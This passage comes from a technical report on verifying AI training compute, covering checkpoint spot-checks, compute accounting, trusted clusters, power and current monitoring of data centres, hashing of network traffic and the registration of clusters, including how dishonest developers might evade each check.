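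Altering a few predictions requires much less change than hiding a training run, so these results matter less for compute thresholds than for detecting sabotage. But they show that the old distance test becomes weak over long intervals.

False alarms are more worrying for a verifier of large runs. Before Su and colleagues tripled the boundary, it rejected up to 0.43% of honest steps. At that rate, 300 checks of an honest run would produce at least one false alarm 73% of the time. Tripling the boundary reduced false alarms, but the wider boundary still rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when the calibration came from a different dataset, so a verifier would need to investigate a failed check before accusing anyone.

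With 2,000-step intervals, having a five-member committee check 5% of a long fine-tuning job increased the computing resources needed by 14.3%. With one-step intervals, the total was more than 16 times that of training alone, because the committee had to load and authenticate so many checkpoints. OVIG also doesn't keep the data private during an audit, so a frontier developer couldn't use it outside a secure facility.

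SciCheck is for scientists who want to verify each other's training runs. The verifier trains a reference model, uses it to judge whether the submitted run's gradient statistics look normal, and re-runs ten randomly chosen 50-step segments of the submitted run. Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

The repeated segments did most of the work. SciCheck rejected every run in which the cheater had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the training data. Some cheaters instead stopped training early and invented the rest of the record:

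| Invented share of the run | Accepted in the tests | Predicted from random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | at most 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | at most 3% |
| 50% | 0% | at most 0.1% |

The gradient statistics barely helped detect invented records, because the cheater had copied those statistics from genuine training. SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two kinds of network and 4.4% of honest runs for the third.

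In one case, the verifier did re-run a partly invented segment but accepted it. The cheater had done 35 of the 50 steps, and the tolerance for that run was loose enough to allow the error from the 15 invented ones.

SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. Nobody would do that for a frontier model. The spot-check took under 1.5 seconds and is the only part that could plausibly be used for large runs. But the 2030 model would have 41 trillion parameters, 41,000 times as many as Su and colleagues trained in their largest test and 80 million times as many as Nguyen and colleagues did. The error rates may be quite different at that size.

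### Storage against recomputation

Saving checkpoints more often makes each check cheaper but takes more storage. If a run of C FLOP has n intervals and each checkpoint takes up M bytes, then

storage = n × M

recomputation for k checks = k × C / n

With 300 checks and the checkpoint sizes that follow from the Chinchilla rule, the figures are:

| Run | Intervals | FLOP in one interval | FLOP for 300 checks | Checkpoint storage |
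|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10^21 | 3×10^23 | 40 petabytes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 million | 10^19 | 3×10^21 | 4 exabytes |
| The 2030 run | 10,000 | 2×10^25 | 6×10^27 | 5.7 exabytes |
| The 2030 run | 1 million | 2×10^23 | 6×10^25 | 570 exabytes |

With 10,000 intervals, checking the smaller run takes about as much compute as training GPT-3, and checking the 2030 run takes 12 times as much as training Grok 4. A million intervals would reduce the compute for checking the 2030 run to about an eighth of what was used to train Grok 4, but the checkpoints would take up about 560 exabytes (560 million terabytes), enough to fill 28 million 20-terabyte hard drives. For the smaller run, a million intervals would mean saving a checkpoint every 5.8 million tokens, which is less than one training step at Meta's largest batch size.

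The best number of intervals depends on the prices of storage and computation. At an assumed $15 per terabyte of storage and $2 per H100-hour, the cheapest choice for the 10^25 FLOP run is roughly 10,000 intervals. Verification then costs about $1.1 million, or 7% of the cost of training. For the 2030 run, the cheapest choice is roughly 100,000 intervals, with 57 exabytes of checkpoints and 6×10^26 FLOP of checks. Verification then costs about $1.8 billion, or 0.6% of the cost of training at the same prices. The share falls because checkpoints grow much more slowly than training compute.

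This saving applies only if the verifier settles for detecting the same percentage of false intervals. One percent of the 2030 run is 2×10^27 FLOP, enough to train Grok 4 four times. To have a 95% chance of detecting 10^25 FLOP of false intervals, the verifier would need to check about 60,000 of a million intervals. The checks would take 1.2×10^28 FLOP, or 6% of the run.

The developer can delete most checkpoints during the run. In SciCheck, it commits to a batch of checkpoints by hashing them, learns which ones the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest. If the 2030 run lasted six months and had a million intervals, it would produce about 230 checkpoints an hour. With hourly draws, the developer would need about 130 petabytes for the current hour's checkpoints and 340 petabytes for those at the start and end of the 300 intervals drawn. The total is less than half an exabyte, compared with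 570 exabytes for keeping every checkpoint.

If the developer knows there will be exactly 300 hourly draws and has already seen all of them, it can safely falsify the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest drawing each interval independently with a fixed probability, so that the developer can't predict later draws from earlier ones. Deleting checkpoints also limits later investigations, because an inspector who finds a suspicious weight snapshot months afterwards may have no checkpoint near it. The developer could keep every hundredth checkpoint for such investigations, which would take 5.7 exabytes of storage.

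### What random checks miss

Sampling finds widespread falsification but usually misses rare cases. If the 2030 run is divided into 10,000 equal intervals, each takes about as much compute as all of GPT-4's training. If only one interval is false, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

A single false interval can hide much more compute than an interval normally contains. A developer could leave a long stretch of training out of the record and present the checkpoints on either side of it as consecutive. Every other interval would be genuine, so re-running a few could miss the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every interval with methods that take little compute, as well as re-running a few. If the missing stretch was long, the weights on either side should be unusually far apart.

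Calculating those distances takes almost no compute, but the verifier has to read every checkpoint. Reading 5.7 exabytes at a terabyte a second would take 66 days. The test also requires the developer to keep each checkpoint until the verifier has measured the distances.

The verifier must also confirm that each interval starts from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and that the last checkpoint matches the finished model. Otherwise a developer could submit a genuine record of one run with the model from another. OVIG enforces these requirements by having the provider commit to a single ordered list of checkpoints, while SciCheck leaves them to a future version.

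### Adding up all the declared work

To look for undeclared runs in known data centres, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which subtracts the declared jobs from the work that the chips did:

undeclared work = work done by the chips − sum of the declared jobs

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, nobody can have used it for one. The declared jobs include training, inference and non-AI work such as physics simulations, and the verifier samples each kind. For example, it can re-run randomly chosen prompts, or the part of a simulation between two saved states.

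The first term is hard to measure. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 ran for 90 days, they would perform 4.0×10^27 FLOP at 35% of their 16-bit peak and 4.6×10^27 at 40%. The difference is more than Grok 4's total training compute, so an error of five percentage points in measuring utilization could hide a frontier run.

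Repeating the declared jobs helps narrow this range because the verifier learns how fast each one should run. If an operator says a job took 20 days and a repeated sample suggests 15, the verifier can ask what the chips were doing for the other five. The same test shows how many operations the program performs in practice, including any repeated calculations of intermediate results. Baker and colleagues would also measure things such as power use, since chips doing undeclared work may draw more power than the declared jobs require.

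A cheating developer also has a reason to overstate the compute used by its other jobs, since it has to explain what its chips were doing while it understates a run near the threshold. It could declare the same job twice, claim that a program performs calculations it skips, or replace a large model with a method that uses less compute to predict the model's answers. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and ask for intermediate results that the substitute method wouldn't produce. Baker and colleagues think finding useless calculations in a program would be the hardest of these tasks.

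Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning to show that someone had done the training they claimed, so it is better suited to this problem than to finding an understated total.

A few checks can be enough if each record covers a small amount of computation. To hide a run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had to misdescribe about 0.2% of its chip-hours. If each record covered one chip for one hour, about 1,400 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Inference can be divided into records like this fairly easily, but a large training job can't, because its chips all work on the same step.

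False records would be so rare that even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. The 1,400 checks would find three false records on average, but if the verifier wrongly rejected 0.43% of honest records, there would also be six false alarms. Baker and colleagues think accounting with external sensors is most useful where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. It would work better for a ban on runs the size of Grok 4 than for the European threshold.

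Scher and Thiergart also think the final step, showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run, is difficult with most methods of classifying jobs. They would exclude data centres too small for such a run. But a state could combine several of these sites to evade a treaty, so the accounting might have to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

### Who owns the trusted cluster

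The checks need to run on computers that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets. Shavit calls these computers a trusted cluster and would disconnect them from outside networks. The developer brings the files behind its hashed transcripts into the cluster, where software confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the chosen training intervals and reports whether they passed.

In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, while the developer controls what leaves the building. The developer's representatives can supervise the operators, search them for storage devices on the way out and shield the room against radio signals. The roles are divided this way because the developer could fake the results if it owned the chips, and the verifier could steal the model if it controlled the exits.

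Both Shavit and Baker and colleagues expect the cluster to be small, but this depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. The 2030 run needs about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months in 8-bit arithmetic. If the verifier also has six months for its 300 checks, the cluster would need:

| Intervals | H100-equivalents in the trusted cluster |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 480,000 |
| 100,000 | 48,000 |
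| 1 million | 4,800 |

The first of these would be a third the size of Colossus 2. The last would have too little memory. A 570-terabyte checkpoint would fill the memory of about 7,100 H100s, and the cluster needs at least that much memory to repeat even a single training step. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed. For a run of 10^25 FLOP with 10,000 intervals, about 55 H100s could do the checks in six months, and just over 50 could hold the checkpoint.

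Shavit suggests that the developer's own data centre could do some of the re-running. The verifier would ask for additional checkpoints within an interval, and the developer would recalculate them. The trusted cluster would then have to repeat only a short stretch between two of the new checkpoints, so the two sides would need to jointly secure far fewer chips. It is not yet known whether a cheater could invent suitable intermediate checkpoints in time.

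The choice of chips for the re-run is also a problem between rival states. Using the developer's type of chip keeps rounding differences small, but the verifier may not trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer convert its program to run on chips the verifier trusts. The results would then differ more, so the verifier would need a wider tolerance. Emulating the original chips in software would avoid the larger differences, but one expert they interviewed estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much computation. Even if the 2030 run were divided into a million intervals, emulating the 300 checks would take three times as much compute as the whole run.

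## Measuring power, current and network traffic at the data centre

A power meter on a data centre's supply cable may show that the chips are training when the operator has declared that they only answer users' questions. It can't show how large a model is or what data it learns from. Unlike re-running part of a training run, this method doesn't require the developer's files or a cluster that both sides trust. The verifier can own the meter, protect it against tampering and install it at an existing site without waiting for new chips.

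### Why training shows up in electricity use

Chips that train one model work in sync. In each training step, they calculate the forward and backward passes, drawing close to full power. They then exchange results so that every chip applies the same update, and they draw less power while they wait for the network. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, rely on published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. For 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that would be a swing of about 21 MW in each cycle.

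The chips may also pause together while they save a checkpoint. According to Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B, a data centre's power draw can change instantly by tens of megawatts when all the chips wait for a checkpoint or an exchange of data. Checkpoints happen much less often than training steps, and Kimpson and colleagues' method relies only on the steps.

Power use can fluctuate as much when a model serves users as it does in training, but without a steady rhythm. The model handles many requests at once, and the mix of requests changes with every token it generates.

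A classifier is a program that uses such differences to label activity as training or other work. Researchers record examples of both, cut the recordings into short windows, and calculate features of each window, such as how fast the current fluctuates and how regularly the pattern repeats. The classifier learns which combinations of features are typical of training, then scores each new window. The verifier sets a threshold, and windows that score above it count as training. A lower threshold catches more training but also produces more false alarms.

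### From a simulated site to a single chip

Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated data because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. In the simulation, one large job gets 90% of the site's peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector classifies the large job as training or inference. It splits five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and searches them for a rhythm of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. In a real run the rhythm drifts, for example when chips overheat or the network is congested, so the detector tracks it from frame to frame with a technique from sonar.

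The detector found every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% at the largest drift tested. It raised false alarms in 1% of the windows without a large training run. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98% of runs when there was no drift but only 23% when the drift was moderate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility meter that records a total every few minutes would miss the pattern.

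This test involved no real chips, so it is weak evidence of how a site with 100,000 of them would look. With Meta's largest batches, a training step of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about six seconds, which is slower than any rhythm the search covered. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. Other regular jobs, such as evaluating a model on a large batch of questions, may also set off the detector, because it responds only to the rhythm.

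Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who try to disguise their training. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In an experiment with a small model, the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute needed.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the cables that power a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting. A classifier correctly labelled 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even though it had not been trained on recordings of the models in the test. Training is easiest to recognize by the optimizer's update, when the chip depends mostly on its memory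 and its current is less noisy. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower sensor would work almost as well.

An accuracy of 97% is not very high for continuous monitoring, because a day has 17,280 five-second windows and the classifier would get about 500 of them wrong on one chip. It would have to combine many windows before raising an alarm. The inference recordings also cover only models processing input text, not generating output token by token.

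Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of training. It learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else. The experiment used one H200, a model with 168 million parameters and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised, though the disguises were not designed to evade this detector.

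When the method ran as a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm whenever it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 training episodes in the test, typically within three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle. But the chip spent less than half an hour of that time generating answers, so the true rate during answer generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

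On 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could instead respond only when many chips are in alarm at once. If each chip were falsely in alarm 0.1% of the time, the upper end of Kimpson's estimate for idle chips, about 100 would be in alarm at any moment. A training run on a tenth of the chips would add 10,000. This works only if false alarms are independent, and a software update that changed the declared work on every chip could trigger false alarms on all of them at once.

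The method also depends on good recordings of every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. In another check, using recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of the answer-writing on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise recordings over several days, and a site that serves many models would need many more recordings. Classifiers have a similar problem. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings of a model reading prompts. One classified 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other classified all of them that way.

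*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses sensors already in the chip. Once a second, it reads nine counters, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Every Nvidia GPU from the Pascal generation onwards has these counters, and reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip, whereas a debugging tool used in another proposal adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. The classifier worked on nine types of GPU. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, its accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty kinds of disguised training but fell to 43% in the hardest case.

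Chip telemetry would be the easiest of these measurements to extend to 100,000 chips, because it needs no new hardware. But the operator's software reads the counters, so a verifier who doesn't trust the operator would first need a secure way to obtain the readings. Tests on nine types of GPU also can't show what the readings look like when 100,000 chips work on one model.

Power measurements can also be used to set an upper limit on how much computation took place, whatever its purpose. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much undeclared computation could have taken place, given a record of power use. Kimpson and colleagues consider this bound weak against a dishonest operator, although it becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work. The bound would therefore be most useful as one input to compute accounting.

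### False alarms across many sites

A small error rate can produce many false alarms when most sites are doing only what they declared. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 large data centres that have declared only inference, and one of them is secretly training. If the detector raises false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the other 999 sites would produce about ten per window, or about 2,900 a day. Even if it flagged the training site in every window, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

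Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows of a whole day. The test adds up the evidence for and against a large training run from each window, and raises an alarm only once the total is strong enough. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, which is consistent with that target. If the verifier starts a new test at each site every day, the 1,000 sites will produce about one false alarm a day. If the test also detects the training site each day, about half of the alarms will be correct.

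The number of sites depends on how small a data centre the verifier wants to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. If all of them had meters and none was secretly training, the false alarms would be:

| Sites | False alarms a day, 1% per five-minute window | False alarms a day, 0.1% per site and day | False alarms a year, 0.1% per site and day |
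|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 960 | 0.3 | 120 |
| 1,325 | 3,800 | 1.3 | 480 |
| 10,000 | 29,000 | 10 | 3,700 |
| 30,000 | 86,000 | 30 | 11,000 |

A verifier could wait for a second alarm the next day before sending anyone to the site. With 1,000 sites and independent errors, two false alarms in a row would happen about once in three years. The errors probably aren't independent, because a site that runs a regular job today may well run the same job tomorrow. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't show that anyone has broken the rules.

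### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

A power meter records how chips behave, but not what they produce. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, so that an auditor can later ask about any part of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. A device on every external link hashes the data that passes through it.
2. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator gets an identical copy through an optical splitter and can check that nothing else is leaving.
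3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. For each, the operator sends the original prompts and answers to a secure facility, which recalculates the answers and checks whether they produce the same hash.

Both sides can observe what the device does, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplies. The verifier never sees the prompts or answers.

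One hash can cover any number of data packets. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, it covers 150 packets with one token in each. If a model writes 120 tokens for one user and then 70 for another, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To check this hash, the facility has to recalculate those 150 tokens. Using larger groups leaves fewer hashes to store but makes each check take more computation. If the facility made only one hash a month, it would have to repeat a month of computation to check it.

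Hashing very small groups of tokens would endanger users' privacy. If each hash covered only one token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

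The storage estimate assumes 100,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, and every packet has its own hash:

| Stored data | Who stores it | Amount a year | Cost of hard drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Verifier | 200 petabytes | about €3.6 million |
| Original outgoing data | Operator | 1,260 petabytes | about €22.5 million |

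Cankaya and colleagues put the operator's storage at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's cost follows from the same price of €500 per 28-terabyte drive. Compression and larger groups of packets could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. With one hash for every 150 packets, for example, the verifier would need only 1.3 petabytes a year.

The hashing isn't expensive either. The cluster would send about 40 gigabytes a second, and a programmable chip that costs around $4,000 can hash that much with a small part of its capacity. Nobody has built the complete device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

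The hashes can't show what happens inside the data centre. A developer could finish an undeclared training run before any of its results left the building. If the developer then used the new model to answer users, re-running a sample with the declared model should reveal the difference. A model the developer didn't use would leave no trace in outgoing traffic. The verifier also needs physical inspections to confirm that data can leave only through the monitored links.

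Even then, information could leave unnoticed, because the checks have to tolerate small deviations in the recalculated text caused by rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem, and they see exact repetition of a model's answers as the most promising solution.

### Costs depend on sites, racks and links

The number of sensors doesn't depend directly on how many operations the chips perform. A site needs a few power meters and a tap on each external link, whether its chips are old or new. The most detailed measurements need one probe per chip, but a faster chip doesn't need a second probe. For 100,000 chips in racks of 72, with two bytes per reading, the figures look like this:

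| Measurement | Sensors | Data a day |
|---|---|---|
| One facility meter, 20 readings a second | 1 | 3.5 megabytes |
| Rack meters, 20 readings a second | about 1,400 | 4.8 gigabytes |
| Nine counters in each chip, one reading a second | no new ones | 160 gigabytes |
| Current probes, 200,000 readings a second | 100,000 | 3.5 petabytes |
| Current probes, 10 million readings a second | 100,000 | 170 petabytes |

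The fast probes would produce too much data to keep, so a computer next to each probe would have to analyse the readings and save only the results. Rack meters look like a reasonable compromise. At an assumed $5,000 each, including installation and protection against tampering, they would cost about $7 million, compared with $1.75 billion to rent the chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour.

A larger run also produces a clearer signal. When N chips work in step, their combined power swings grow in proportion to N. Kimpson and colleagues expect the fluctuations from each chip's own power management to grow only as √N, because they are independent and partly cancel. Llama 3.1 405B used about 16,000 chips, and the 2030 run might use two million, each eight times as fast as an H100. The training signal would then be about 120 times as strong and the background fluctuations about 11 times as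 strong, so the ratio of signal to background would be about 11 times as high. This calculation leaves out other interference, such as a second large job at the same site.

A larger model is also easier to notice in network traffic. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 2030 model would occupy about 82 terabytes, or 0.0065% of the 1,260 petabytes that the example cluster sends in a year. If the weights left through the monitored links, about 46,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding part of them. The model from a 10^25 FLOP run would occupy about 0.6 terabytes, and it would take 6.5 million checks to have the same chance of finding part of it.

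The facility meter becomes less useful as data centres grow if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. One percent of Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in about three weeks. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the detector found every run that used at least 20% of the site's power, but they did not test shares close to 1%. Rack meters would help, because a run that is small for the site may still fill whole racks.

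### Text generation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could undermine power monitoring even for very large runs, because much of its compute goes to generating attempts at a task, which is the same kind of work as answering users. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the total if the model trains once on everything it generates. That share rises to between 77% and 91% if the model generates 10 to 30 attempts for each one it trains on, the ratio Meta used when generating fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 405B. Generation probably takes up an even larger share of chip time, because chips usually reach a lower utilization when generating text.

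In reinforcement learning, the weight updates still produce the usual training pattern, but they may take up only a small part of the run. If separate chips generate the attempts, their power use may look just like that of chips serving users. A verifier could then detect some training but badly underestimate its size. The European guidelines also count discarded attempts, so the part of the run that is hard to recognize can make up most of the compute they count. Neither the simulation of facility power nor the two experiments with current probes included reinforcement learning.

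Network records might narrow this gap, because answers to users leave the data centre while most attempts in reinforcement learning stay inside. If the chips appear to generate far more text than the site sends out, the verifier can ask what the rest was for. The extra text may have an innocent explanation, though, because many models generate long chains of reasoning that users never see.

### Registering clusters

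A verifier can only put meters and network taps at sites it knows about. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that developers could spread even runs above today's legal thresholds over many small sites, and recommends that regulators require registration for clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory. The cluster threshold in the former US executive order didn't include memory.

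Public information can't replace such a register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for the largest facilities. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, so a regulator could begin by asking those companies where their chips are.
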